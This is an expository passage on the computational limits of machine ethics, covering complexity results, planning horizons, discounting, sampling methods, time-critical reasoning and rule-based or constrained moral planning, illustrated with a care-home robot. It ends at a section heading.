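Lindner and colleagues labeled pushing as bad, so their deontological principle forbids it. A problem is co-NP-complete if swapping its "yes" and "no" answers gives an NP-complete problem. When the answer to a co-NP-complete problem is "no", there is evidence for it that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence might be a list of actions the robot could have skipped to prevent a harm.

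Judging a plan by the deontological principle is easy because the computer only has to check whether any action is labelled bad. Judging whether a plan avoids harm is harder. Suppose the robot's plan gives Ada two doses of a drug, either of which is enough to make her ill. Skipping either dose alone would not prevent her illness, but skipping both would. The computer may therefore have to consider every subset of the plan's actions. A plan of 20 actions has about a million subsets, and one of 40 has about a trillion.

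Lindner and colleagues showed how to turn any planning problem into the question of whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism. Suppose a robot's plan earns 1 point, but the robot could have earned 2 by also reaching the problem's goal. The plan is permissible only if that goal was unreachable. Deciding whether a goal is reachable is PSPACE-complete in this kind of planning, so judging the plan is at least as hard.

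The proof shows that the calculation is hard because the plan must be the best one available, not because its consequences must be considered. If the care home required only that the final state score at least 4, a computer could check a plan by running through it once and adding up the result. Pulling the lever would pass, with 5 points for the survivors and −1 for the man who dies. Asimov's first law does not require maximising anything, but it is as hard to apply as utilitarianism because it also requires comparing the plan with every alternative.

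Even when a rule is easy to check, finding a plan that follows it and reaches the robot's goal can be hard. A robot can satisfy the deontological principle without any planning by doing nothing, but then Ada will not get her medicine. To find a permissible plan that reaches its goal, the robot can delete the forbidden actions and plan with the rest. This is still an ordinary planning problem, so it is PSPACE-complete.

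The easy check also works only if someone has labelled the actions correctly. A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to run, but Stenseke notes that the robot must recognise X and that Y must be right every time X occurs. For a car, "do not harm others" mostly means not hitting people at speed, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in many ways and has to predict the effects of its actions to avoid them. Once a rule refers to what an action causes or risks, the robot faces much the same inference problems as a utilitarian one.

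The results of Reynolds and of Lindner and colleagues may be compatible, although Stenseke and Balkenius describe them as conflicting. Lindner and colleagues used the simplest possible version of deontology, in which the robot only has to read labels. A theory that requires the robot to work out its duties could easily take exponential time. So whether rules require less computation depends on what they contain and how much of the work their writers have already done.

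The same paper reports a small experiment in which a program saved that work for later use. Three algorithms made 300 decisions in an environment of ten situations, where each action had a fixed value between −40 and +40. One algorithm tried every action in a situation, stored the best as a rule, and used the rule whenever the situation came up again. It did as well as an algorithm that compared all the actions every time, with one-twentieth of the computation. However, the same ten situations kept returning with the same values, and a care robot's situations would be much less regular.

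### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke considered rules and learning as well as consequentialism, and found similar difficulties in all of them. He "firmly" concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible." If a perfect machine is one that quickly finds the exact best action in every possible environment, he is almost certainly right, though most of the argument relies on the unproved belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The implications for a robot in one particular building are much less clear.

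Hardness results describe the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the cases that arise in practice are easy. The robot with 480 minutes of battery and 30 tasks, for example, can avoid trying a billion selections by filling in a table with one row for each task and one column for each minute. Each entry records the greatest benefit the robot can get from the tasks so far in that much time. The table has only 14,400 entries, and each one follows from two entries in the row above. The method becomes slow only if the task lengths are extremely large or precise numbers, which a care robot's schedule does not need. Similarly, modern programs for the switches-and-lamp problem often solve industrial cases with very large numbers of variables, although they would fail on some much smaller ones.

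Stenseke acknowledges that an exponential method is harmless if the input stays small, as with four actions, which give only 15 or 64 plans. Sometimes only one part of the input causes the exponential growth, so a designer who keeps that part small can let the rest grow. But a method that takes $n^{100}$ steps is tractable by definition and useless in practice. A designer can use the classification to judge how a problem scales, but not whether a given robot will respond in time.

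Better hardware is a weaker solution, because each further 0.1 seconds the robot looks ahead multiplies the number of sequences by ten. In the three-second example, a computer a thousand times faster could examine sequences three choices longer in the same 0.1 seconds, so the robot could look 1.1 seconds ahead instead of 0.8. A quantum computer could in principle search an unstructured list in about the square root of the usual number of steps. If it ran as many steps a second as the original computer, the robot could look 1.6 seconds ahead.

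Stenseke also restricted his analysis to exact answers, because he took moral theories to require the best action, not one nearly as good. He asked how anyone could justify accepting a particular distance from the best, and gave the example of a dilemma in which the best option is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. That is a serious loss if the units are lives. But if the approximation were worth 99.9, few people would call the robot immoral for choosing it. The important quantity is the regret, the moral value lost by acting on the approximation. A proof that the exact answer is hard to find does not establish how large the regret will be. Some problems, such as the restless bandit, are also hard to approximate, so a designer can't assume that the regret will be small.

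An exact calculation is also less useful when its inputs are rough. In the first example with Ada and Ben, a small error in Ada's predicted chance of falling was enough to change the robot's choice. Finding the exact maximum of the formula would not correct that error, and the robot would often do better to spend the time looking at Ada again.

Chess programs are an encouraging comparison. No program can calculate perfect play from the opening position, but computers have been beating world champions since 1997 by examining a tiny fraction of the possible continuations and estimating the rest. A care robot can't learn by failing repeatedly with real residents, and a possibility it overlooks might end with someone dying. Still, chess shows that a machine can be far from perfect and much better than people facing the same hard problems.

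A requirement that nobody can meet is also a poor standard for judging a robot. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that in designing moral systems for machines "ought does require able", and rules out intractable systems such as Asimov's laws. The same argument would rule out a duty to always find the action with the highest expected utility, but would allow a duty to choose the best action the robot can find before Ada reaches the wet floor.

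## Shorter horizons, fewer people and sampled futures

A robot can keep its moral utility function but compute only part of it, so that it can choose before Ada reaches the wet floor. It can look fewer steps ahead, treat several people as one, or simulate only a few of the possible futures. Stenseke says such shortcuts aim for an answer that is "good enough" for the available resources. The quality of the answer depends on what the shortcut leaves out.

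### Breadth against depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, a workshop paper, describe the choice as one between breadth and depth. Breadth, $b$, is the number of people or groups that the robot represents separately, plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth, $H$, is the number of steps ahead that it evaluates. The robot can afford any combination for which

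$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p \le B$$

where $\alpha$ is the cost of storing one person or influence, $\beta$ is the cost of simulating it, $p \ge 1$ sets how fast that cost grows with depth, and $B$ is the computing budget.

Let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $p$ all be 1 and let $B$ be 1000. A breadth of 10 then allows a horizon of 99 steps, and a breadth of 100 allows 9. Influences between people use up the budget faster than the people themselves. Twenty residents who never affect one another have a breadth of 20, which allows a horizon of 49 steps. If each of them can affect every other, the 190 pairs raise the breadth to 210 and the horizon shrinks to 3 steps.

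The formula counts the computation needed to simulate one plan, but not to search for the best one. Kanwal and colleagues' more general version multiplies the computation for one plan by the number of plans the robot must compare, which can grow exponentially with depth. With ten possible actions per step and no shortcuts, the robot with a breadth of 10 could look one step ahead instead of 99. Search also reduces how much further the robot can look by ignoring people. In the simple model, cutting the breadth to a tenth lets it look about ten times as far. If it has to try every sequence of actions, with ten choices at each step, the same cut adds at most one step.

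### Two ways to calm a social network

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with a small model of content moderation. Its network has two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who links the two pairs. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. A sanction immediately reduces a user's polarisation and cuts their influence on others to a tenth of what it was. It also causes resentment, which pushes polarisation back up and fades by 5 per cent a step. The score penalises polarisation and, more lightly, disagreement between linked users. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

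| Horizon | No sanctions | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

With a horizon of 2, the planner sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. The connector's resentment then spreads through the whole network. With a horizon of 10, the planner accounts for this spread and sanctions only the extremists. The shorter horizon gives a regret of about 0.32.

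Extending the planner's horizon from two moments to six would triple its work without correcting its mistake. Running the model forward with the published parameters shows that the planner's choice changes only when it counts the first seven moments.

Merging people can cause the same loss. If the planner treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it has to sanction all three or none, so it can't choose the best policy at any depth. The regret is again about 0.32. Merging only the two extremists causes no loss, because the best policy treats them alike. In the care home, suppose leaving a night light on is worth 20 to Ada, who might otherwise fall, and −8 to Ben, who can't sleep with it. A robot that treats them as one group, "the residents of the east corridor", turns both lights on and scores 12, while lighting only Ada's room would score 20.

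These figures come from invented parameters, so they show that the errors are possible, not how common they are. The framework also favours the simplified planner, because it counts only the computation needed to simulate the merged groups but scores each plan by what would actually happen to every individual. A robot that merged Ada and Ben would probably mispredict how each would behave, and one that left Clara out would give no weight to anything that happened to her.

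The framework also overstates how far ahead a robot can usefully plan, because it assumes that the planner's model of the world is correct. If each simulated step has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong in a way that matters, a prediction has about a 36 per cent chance of still being sound after 20 steps, and less than a 1 per cent chance after 99. A robot with such a model would do better to use its computing time to consider more people than to simulate the last 80 steps.

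### What stopping early can cost

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, there is a limit to how much the robot can miss. If no single step can add or subtract more than $R_{max}$, everything after the first $H$ steps is worth at most

$$\sum_{t=H}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{max} = \frac{\gamma^H R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $R_{max}$ is 1, no future can score more than 10. A robot that looks 10 steps ahead may miss up to 3.5 points, and one that looks 44 steps ahead misses less than 0.1, or 1 per cent of the maximum. The regret can be up to twice as large as the missing part, which may lower the score of the plan the robot chose and raise the score of the one it rejected. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the robot has to look 459 steps ahead to reduce the missing part to the same 1 per cent of the maximum.

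The limit is reassuring only if later harms matter less. With one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.9, a fall that would score −80 if it happened now scores −0.14 if it happens in a minute. The robot would let Ada fall a minute from now to spare Ben a loss of 0.2 in the next second. Kanwal and colleagues assume a discount factor without defending it, and many philosophers and economists would refuse to discount later harms. The economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

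The usual defence of discounting is that later effects are less certain, but that uncertainty belongs in the robot's probabilities, where it can differ from one effect to another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each minute that a nurse comes by and puts right whatever the robot has done. An effect then lasts for at least $t$ minutes with probability $0.9^t$, which has the same form as a discount. This applies only to effects a nurse can put right, such as a missed drink, and not to a broken hip.

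Some people would still accept a small discount on welfare itself, such as 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the robot would have to look about 460 years ahead before the part it left out fell to 1 per cent of the total. Any rate steep enough to shorten the calculation is too steep to defend morally, because it gives Ada's fall almost no weight. A robot that plans in seconds therefore uses discounting to limit computation, not to reflect how much future welfare matters.

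The robot can do better by ending each simulated future with an estimate of how things will go from there, instead of scoring everything after the horizon as zero. The score for a future that ends with Ada on the floor would then include her weeks in hospital, even though the simulation stopped after ten seconds. The main difficulty is getting good estimates, but if none is wrong by more than $\delta$, the regret is at most $2\delta$, even without discounting.

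### Consequences nobody can foresee

A longer horizon can't capture unknowable consequences. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on such consequences. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a course handout, he argued that many actions help determine which people will come to exist, which has vast effects that we can't know, and that the foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean".

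In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which delays other people, and eventually changes when some couple conceives. A different child is born, and everything that child does counts among the consequences. A care robot that keeps a nurse talking at the end of her shift has the same kind of effects.

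Greaves argues that the effects don't fade over time, because the number of people affected grows from one generation to the next, and that they don't cancel out either. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one point, the total is typically about 80 points from zero, while reading to Ada is worth 5.

Greaves replies that an agent should choose by expected consequences. The robot has no more reason to think that the delay leads to a kinder child and leaving promptly to a crueller one than the other way round. If it gives the two possibilities equal probability, they don't affect which option has the better expected consequences. Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, which can produce contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover might give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (one of ten colours).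 Greaves thinks the principle is much safer here than Lenman does, and she seems right, because the robot is comparing two symmetrical possibilities and has no competing way to divide up the cases.

Others have answered Lenman differently. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act. An online post that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that the question of what matters is separate from whether anyone can track it.

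Greaves's reply implies that the robot can stop looking ahead once its predictions no longer favour one option over another, since anything later adds nothing to the comparison. That point is usually more than ten seconds away. The robot can't know who will be born because Ada fell, but it can easily foresee that a woman of her age with a broken hip will be in pain for weeks.

Greaves thinks a problem remains in what she calls complex cases, where there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a helpful robot might give the nurses more time for each resident, or it might lead the home to employ fewer nurses. Indifference doesn't apply, because the two possibilities aren't symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem more widespread.

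*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for leaving out such consequences when an agent is clueless about them, and concludes that the rules favour helping people in the near term. The rules seem to offer a principled defence of a short horizon, which discounting failed to provide. But both can rank options in a circle, so a robot that followed either would no longer be maximising a utility function. Kollin and colleagues argue that an agent applying the rules over time can at least avoid a cycle of choices that leaves it worse off.

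### Sampling a few futures

Within any horizon, there are usually far more possible futures than the robot can examine. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a random sample can be enough. Their method needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns one possible next state, with its reward:

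1. From the present state, simulate each of the $k$ actions $C$ times.
2. Do the same from every state this produces, and continue for $H$ levels.
3. Work back from the last level. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of the $C$ states that followed it, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
4. Take the action with the highest value at the start.

The work grows as $(kC)^H$, regardless of the number of possible states. Each additional person on the floor greatly increases an exact planner's work, but this method needs the same number of simulated steps for four people as for one. That number rises steeply with the horizon. With three actions and ten samples of each, looking three steps ahead takes about 27,000 simulated steps, and looking six ahead takes about 730 million.

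Kearns and colleagues proved that the result comes within any chosen distance of the best possible value, but the proof requires far too many samples for a robot. With three actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 point out of 10 would take a horizon of 79 and about 56 billion samples of each action. The whole tree would have more than $10^{880}$ simulated steps. In practice a designer has to pick much smaller numbers and give up the guarantee.

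The robot can reduce the work to about its square root by taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. It can also merge identical states at the same level, so if only 500 states are reachable, no level has more than 500.

The exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues imagine a tree in which the planner turns left or right at each of $H$ steps and only one final leaf has a reward. Any method that relies on a simulator alone has to try a large share of the $2^H$ leaves to find it, and a tree with 30 steps has about a billion leaves. A robot in a care home has more clues to work with. Once it has fetched Ada's frame, it can see that she is safer, even though the rest of its plan has yet to play out.

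*Monte Carlo tree search*, which became famous through programs that play Go, uses such clues. It runs one simulated future at a time and spends more of them on actions that have done well so far. A common version picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{X}_a$ is the average score of action $a$ so far, $n_a$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of simulations, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the care robot has simulated going to Ben 80 times, with an average of 2, and staying with Ada 20 times, with an average of −1.8. If $c$ is 20, going gets $2 + 4.8 = 6.8$ and staying gets $-1.8 + 9.6 = 7.8$. The next simulation therefore tries staying, which looks worse but has had less of a hearing. The search applies the same rule at every step of the plan that it has already explored, and finishes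 each future with quick, often random, choices.

This lets the search explore promising plans deeply and the others hardly at all. It also works when the robot can't see everything, because each simulation can start by sampling a possible present state, with Ben in pain in some and only thirsty in others. The search can miss the danger in a plan that looks good in most simulations, because it may try the plan thousands of times before it follows the one branch that ends badly.

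### How a sampler misses a death

Suppose mopping the kitchen now is worth 5, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone slips and dies, which scores −10,000. The expected utility of mopping now is $5 - 10 = -5$. Waiting until everyone is in bed scores 0, so the robot should wait.

If the robot simulates mopping 100 times, the chance that no simulation contains a death is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent. It then estimates the value of mopping at 5 and decides to mop. In nearly all the remaining cases it sees one death, estimates the value at −95, and refuses. Its estimates are right on average, but it makes the wrong decision about nine times out of ten. With 1000 simulations it still sees no death 37 per cent of the time, and it needs about 3000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

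The proof by Kearns and colleagues has the same difficulty, because the number of samples it requires grows at least with the square of the largest possible value. Extending the scale from −100 to −10,000 therefore multiplies the number of samples by at least 10,000. This makes a moral utility function that gives death a very large negative score much harder to sample than one that gives it a small negative score.

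The designer can make the simulator produce more accidents than really happen and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a fatal slip occurs in 10 per cent of the simulations instead of 0.1 per cent, each one is counted for a hundredth as much. Among 100 simulations there will be about ten slips, which together give the correct average of −10. The robot now decides wrongly at most 6 per cent of the time with the same amount of computing. But somebody has to choose which accidents to make more frequent, so the robot will go on missing any that nobody thought of, such as a resident choking.

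### Deciding when to stop thinking

A robot seldom knows how long it has, so it helps to use a method that can give an answer whenever it is interrupted. Monte Carlo tree search can do this by returning the action it has tried most. For their own method, Kearns and colleagues suggest *iterative deepening*, in which the robot runs a quick, shallow search, keeps its answer, and repeats with more samples and a longer horizon while time remains. If each extra level takes 30 times as long, all the earlier searches together add only about 3 per cent to the time the last one takes.

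A method that can give an answer at any time does not always give a better one with more time, as the moderation example showed. The robot also has to decide when to stop calculating and act. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) calls a situation time-critical if the expected value of an outcome falls the longer the decision-maker delays. The robot then has to judge whether another second of thought will improve its choice by more than the delay reduces that value.

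Suppose the right action scores 100 points, the wrong one scores 0, and each second of delay subtracts 4. If the robot acts now, it has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Computing for one second raises this to 80 per cent, two seconds to 85, and three to 87.5.

| Seconds of thought | Chance of being right | Value at 4 points a second | Value at 12 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70 | **70** |
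| 1 | 80% | 76 | 68 |
| 2 | 85% | **77** | 61 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75.5 | 51.5 |

The robot should think for two seconds, or not at all if the situation is worsening three times as fast.

Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe a medical program from around 1990, called Protos, that makes this judgement while a patient waits. It chooses between two treatments according to how probable a disease is. Let $g$ be what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and $\ell$ what a patient without it loses. The program should treat if the probability is above

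$$p^* = \frac{\ell}{\ell + g}$$

If $g$ is 100 and $\ell$ is 40, the threshold is 0.29. If delay has cut the gain to 60, it rises to 0.4.

As Protos computes, it narrows the gap between an upper and a lower limit on the probability of the disease. If both limits are on the same side of the threshold, it acts, because more computation can't change the decision. Otherwise it estimates the *expected value of computation*, which is how much another short burst of computation is expected to improve the decision, minus the expected loss from the delay. When this value is no longer positive, it acts using the midpoint between the limits as the probability.

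Rutledge, an emergency physician, estimated the harm caused by delay. The method measures the risk of instant, painless death that someone would accept to be rid of the illness, if the alternative were treatment at a given time. The accepted risk rises as treatment gets later, and the increase per second is the harm of delay, expressed in *micromorts*, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

In one case, a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart has either heart failure or too little blood. Heart failure is treated with a drug that removes fluid, and low blood volume with an infusion that adds it. The wrong treatment can kill. Protos computed for 115 seconds, until the lower limit crossed the threshold, and recommended treating heart failure. When Horvitz and Rutledge changed the case to give the patient even lower blood pressure, the value of that treatment decayed eight times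 as fast, and Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before the lower limit had crossed the threshold.

By the program's decay rates, the first patient lost about 11 per cent of the value of correct treatment while waiting, and the second lost about 21 per cent. If Protos had taken 115 seconds over the second patient too, the loss would have been 60 per cent. These times are a poor guide to speeds on modern hardware, and even at the time other algorithms could solve these networks faster. The reasoning still applies to any robot that cannot easily wait for its calculation to finish.

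Protos evaluated computation one burst at a time, which can lead to errors. In a variant of the example, the first second of thought achieves nothing and the second raises the chance of being right from 70 to 95 per cent. With 4 points lost per second, thinking for one second scores 66, so the robot acts at once for 70, even though thinking for two seconds would have scored 87. Horvitz and Rutledge also saw the opposite error, where each burst looked worthwhile while the patient's prospects kept getting worse. They began to look two or more bursts ahead. That also takes time, and calculating exactly how long to think can use up much of the time it was meant to save.

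Greater urgency, represented by a faster decay, sometimes made Protos deliberate for longer, because the threshold moved along with the narrowing limits and stayed between them. Small changes in the decay rate also sometimes changed the recommended treatment, so an error in the designer's estimate of that rate can matter as much as an error in the utilities.

Unlike Protos, a robot can act while it is still calculating. If Ada is heading for the wet floor, the robot can start moving toward her at once and work out on the way whether to take her arm, call to her or fetch a nurse. Little is lost if the robot then changes its plan, provided that it doesn't keep switching, as the e-puck did between two others in danger.

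## Replacing the calculation with rules and learned judgements

A robot that shortens its moral calculation still has to do it while Ada is walking toward the wet floor. The designer can instead do most of the work beforehand and give the robot a list of rules, a table of actions or a trained neural network, which it can use more quickly. The robot may then never compute a utility, but its designer can still use a utility function to choose its rules.

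### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished between using utility as the standard of what is right and using it as a procedure for deciding what to do. He argued that a common complaint about act utilitarianism, that nobody has the time or knowledge to work out which act has the best consequences, applies only to its use as a decision procedure.

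A designer does need a procedure, and can use the standard to compare possible ones. In the first example with Ada and Ben, answering Ben's call was worth 2 and staying with Ada was worth −1.8. When Ada is restless and has an even chance of falling, answering is worth −30. Suppose one call in ten comes at such a time, and the delay from a full calculation would lower the score by 1 point.

| Procedure | Average score per call |
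|---|---|
| Always stay with Ada | −1.8 |
| Always answer the call | −1.2 |
| Answer unless Ada is restless | **1.62** |
| Calculate every time | 0.62 |

A utilitarian designer should install the rule with one exception, even though the robot will then not calculate at all.

The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory on this division of labour in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned as children, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they reason as act utilitarians, mainly to choose good principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and speed, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" who could manage only intuition. Real people fall somewhere between the two. A robot's makers can do the critical thinking for it before it leaves the factory.

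Daniel Dennett was less confident about the critical level. In "The Moral First Aid Manual", a 1986 lecture, he argued that no one can compute consequences in real time, and he doubted that anyone could do it even with time to spare. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It might count as a disaster, or as a blessing if the fright it caused prevented something worse. Years later, nobody could say whether its total utility was positive or negative.

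Dennett compared moral decisions to a philosophy department that must award one fellowship by a deadline and receives 250,000 applications. One person spending an hour on each would need about 125 working years to read them. A sensible department throws out most of them by some crude test, perhaps draws lots, looks harder at what remains, and votes. Dennett thought people deliberate in much the same way, and that they need "conversation-stoppers", such as "but I promised", to end the deliberation.

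If he is right, nobody can fill in a table like the one above for all consequences. A care home could still try each procedure for a month and count the falls and the hours of pain. Counting these outcomes is a much weaker standard than summing all consequences, but a designer can apply it.

### When the robot knows the rule is wrong

A robot that follows good rules will sometimes do worse than it could have by breaking them, and it may know this at the time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused utilitarians of "rule worship" if they kept to a rule in such cases. Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* describes a care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. Its patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down, so keeping the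 rule would leave the patient in pain for no benefit.

Hare's reply was that people who look for exceptions find too many of them. Someone with a firm disposition to keep good rules will do better over a lifetime, even though some individual acts turn out worse. How well this works for a robot depends on how often the robot is wrong when it is sure. Suppose relief is worth 20 and a harmful dose scores −1000. If the robot is wrong in a fraction $e$ of the cases where it judges the drug safe, breaking the rule is worth

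$$20(1-e) - 1000e$$

which is positive only if $e$ is below about 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, the robot loses 31 points on average each time it breaks the rule. In that case it doesn't really know that the drug is harmless, because its record doesn't justify its confidence.

Staff at the home can measure $e$ by having the robot record what it would have done alone whenever the supervisor is reachable, then comparing this with the supervisor's answer. If the robot is wrong one time in 500, keeping the rule does more harm than good, and the designers should add an exception for lost connections. People can't easily run this check on themselves, so Hare's reply is weaker for robots than for people.

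Adding exceptions one at a time also has a limit, which Scheutz shows with a simple robot. The robot starts with a rule of the form "in situation S, do A", and its designer adds a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the designer forbids that too. Eventually the list covers every option in some situation, and the robot has to rank them by how bad they are.

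Scheutz considered a "moral utility function" covering sequences of situations from the past into the future, but he questioned whether a robot could evaluate it in a reasonable time. He also thought designers could work out the answers in advance only in limited domains, because new situations keep arising that nobody listed. He wanted robots to reason explicitly about duties, norms and values as people do, though he granted that nobody yet knew what human moral competence consists of.

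### Kuipers's fast rules and slow corrections

Kuipers's answer to unlisted situations is to let the robot's rules grow. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, represents moral knowledge as a collection of cases $\langle S, A, S', v\rangle$, where $S$ is a situation, $A$ is an action, $S'$ is the result and $v$ is a verdict of good or bad. The robot uses them at several speeds:

1. In an emergency, it finds the stored cases most like the present one, adapts the actions that went well and avoids those that went badly.
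2. Afterwards, when it has time, it works out whether the result was good and stores a new case.
3. Much later, it condenses clusters of similar cases into rules that forbid or require an action.
4. Slower still, people and robots exchange examples and justifications, and the norms of the whole community shift.

Suppose the robot comes back from Ben's room and finds Ada halfway out of her chair, reaching for her walking frame. Nobody is hurt, but the robot looks for an earlier point at which a different choice would have helped, and finds that it could have put the frame beside her before it left. After enough evenings like this, "put the frame within reach before leaving" becomes a rule that takes almost no time to apply. Kuipers had earlier described this as "compiling" the results of deliberation into rules.

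Utilitarian analysis belongs to the second step because it is slow even for experts. In medicine, a proper decision analysis requires listing the possible outcomes, searching the literature for their probabilities and interviewing the patient about what matters to her. The analyst then has to test whether small errors in any of these would change the answer.

Kuipers offered the design as a sketch with a list of open problems, and one of his own illustrations shows a weakness in it. He compares the boundary between right and wrong acts to a fractal, a shape that stays jagged however closely one looks. Near such a boundary, two almost identical situations can call for opposite actions, so the most similar stored case may be the wrong one to copy. Adding cases shrinks the region where this can happen but doesn't eliminate it. Robots do have one advantage over people, which is that when one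 robot learns from a new case, its makers may be able to copy the lesson to every similar robot, along with any mistakes.

Kuipers also argues that agents who maximise their own utility destroy trust. Besides the shared pasture, he uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each gets one year in jail, and if both testify, each gets three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets four years. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners both testify and serve six years between them. They would serve only two if both stayed silent, but each would have to trust the other, and a selfish agent exploits trust.

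As with the herders, this is an argument against selfish utility functions and for moral ones. A prisoner who minimises the total number of years stays silent whatever the other does, because silence reduces the total from 4 to 2 if the other stays silent and from 6 to 4 if the other doesn't.

Kuipers has a better case against calculating on the spot. In his version of the organ case, the healthy man whose organs could save five patients is sedated for a colonoscopy. If only the people in the hospital count, killing him saves a net four lives. But Kuipers points out that if people knew surgeons did such things, many would avoid colonoscopies and die of undetected cancers. A utilitarian who looks far enough ahead would therefore spare the man. A robot that looks only ten minutes ahead would kill him unless it had a rule that contained the result of the longer calculation. If the surgeon could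 be sure of secrecy, this argument would give no reason to spare the man, and people who think killing him would still be wrong need a rule that doesn't depend on the calculation.

### Planning within moral limits

A designer can impose such a rule as a limit on an ordinary planner. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, describe robots that pursue a task while a separate moral principle restricts how they do it. The designer supplies three things: a model of the task, such as an MDP, an "ethical context" with the facts the principle needs, and the principle $\rho$, a test that every policy $\pi$ either passes or fails. The planner then solves

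$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

where $V^\pi$ measures how well the policy performs the task. With everything in one score, a large enough task reward could outweigh a duty. Here it can't, because a policy that fails the test is not available at any price.

The principle may make the task go worse. Nashed and colleagues call the greatest loss in any state the *price of morality*:

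$$\psi = \max_s \left| V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \right|$$

Here $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy that passes the test and $\pi^*$ is the best policy without it.

Some principles, such as a list of forbidden states, need no model of other people. Utilitarianism does, so the paper adds a *moral community*, the set of agents whose welfare counts, and gives the planner a list of possible states and a value function for each member it models. It then defines three principles, each with a tolerance $\tau$:

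- **Act utilitarianism:** every action must bring the community's total expected value within $\tau$ of the best available.
- **The Golden Rule:** no action may lower any member's expected value by more than $\tau$.
- **The veil of ignorance**, after the philosopher John Rawls: the robot's own prospects must be within $\tau$ of those of anyone in the same situation, ignoring certain facts, such as which lane each car is in.

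In the care home, suppose Ada's and Ben's scores both start at zero. Going to Ben lowers Ada's score by 8 points on average, and staying lowers Ben's by 11.8. Under the Golden Rule with a tolerance of 10, the robot must go. With a tolerance of 12, it may do either, and it picks whichever suits its task. With a tolerance of 5, neither action satisfies the rule.

Nashed and colleagues tested the principles on a simulated car that has the right of way where two lanes merge into one. The car can let others in or drive on, and without a moral principle it never lets them in. Every car loses 1 point for each time step until it reaches the single lane, so the tolerance is roughly a delay to other drivers.

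| Principle | No policy passes | Always yields | Sometimes yields | Never yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 3.8 or more |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | 0.48 or more |
| Golden Rule, extra accident risk | Below 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 or more |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | Below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 or more |

*The entries are the tolerances that produce each kind of policy.*

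The tolerance matters at least as much as the choice of theory. A "utilitarian" car always yields at a tolerance of 1.7 and never at 4. Someone has to choose the tolerance, just as someone had to choose −80 for Ada's fall.

When no policy passes, the planner stops without choosing one. Nashed and colleagues regard this as a benefit because it makes designers ask whether a machine should be doing the job at all. That is sensible before the robot goes into service, but a robot already standing between Ada and Ben has to do something.

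The moral test can take far longer than the planning. With two actions, four other cars and 100 states for each car, the utilitarian principle needs up to about 4.8 billion operations by the paper's formula. The veil of ignorance, with one hidden fact, needs at most 120,000, because it makes no predictions about how others will respond. In practice the planner produced policies for problems of this size in under a second, because most of the possible changes have a probability of zero and can be skipped. All this happens before the car moves, so on the road it only has to look up the action for its present state.

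The limits depend heavily on the predictions behind them. When the researchers replaced the model of how the car's actions affect other drivers with a uniform guess, the utilitarian principle always let the car drive on, whatever the tolerance.

### Robots that read a constitution

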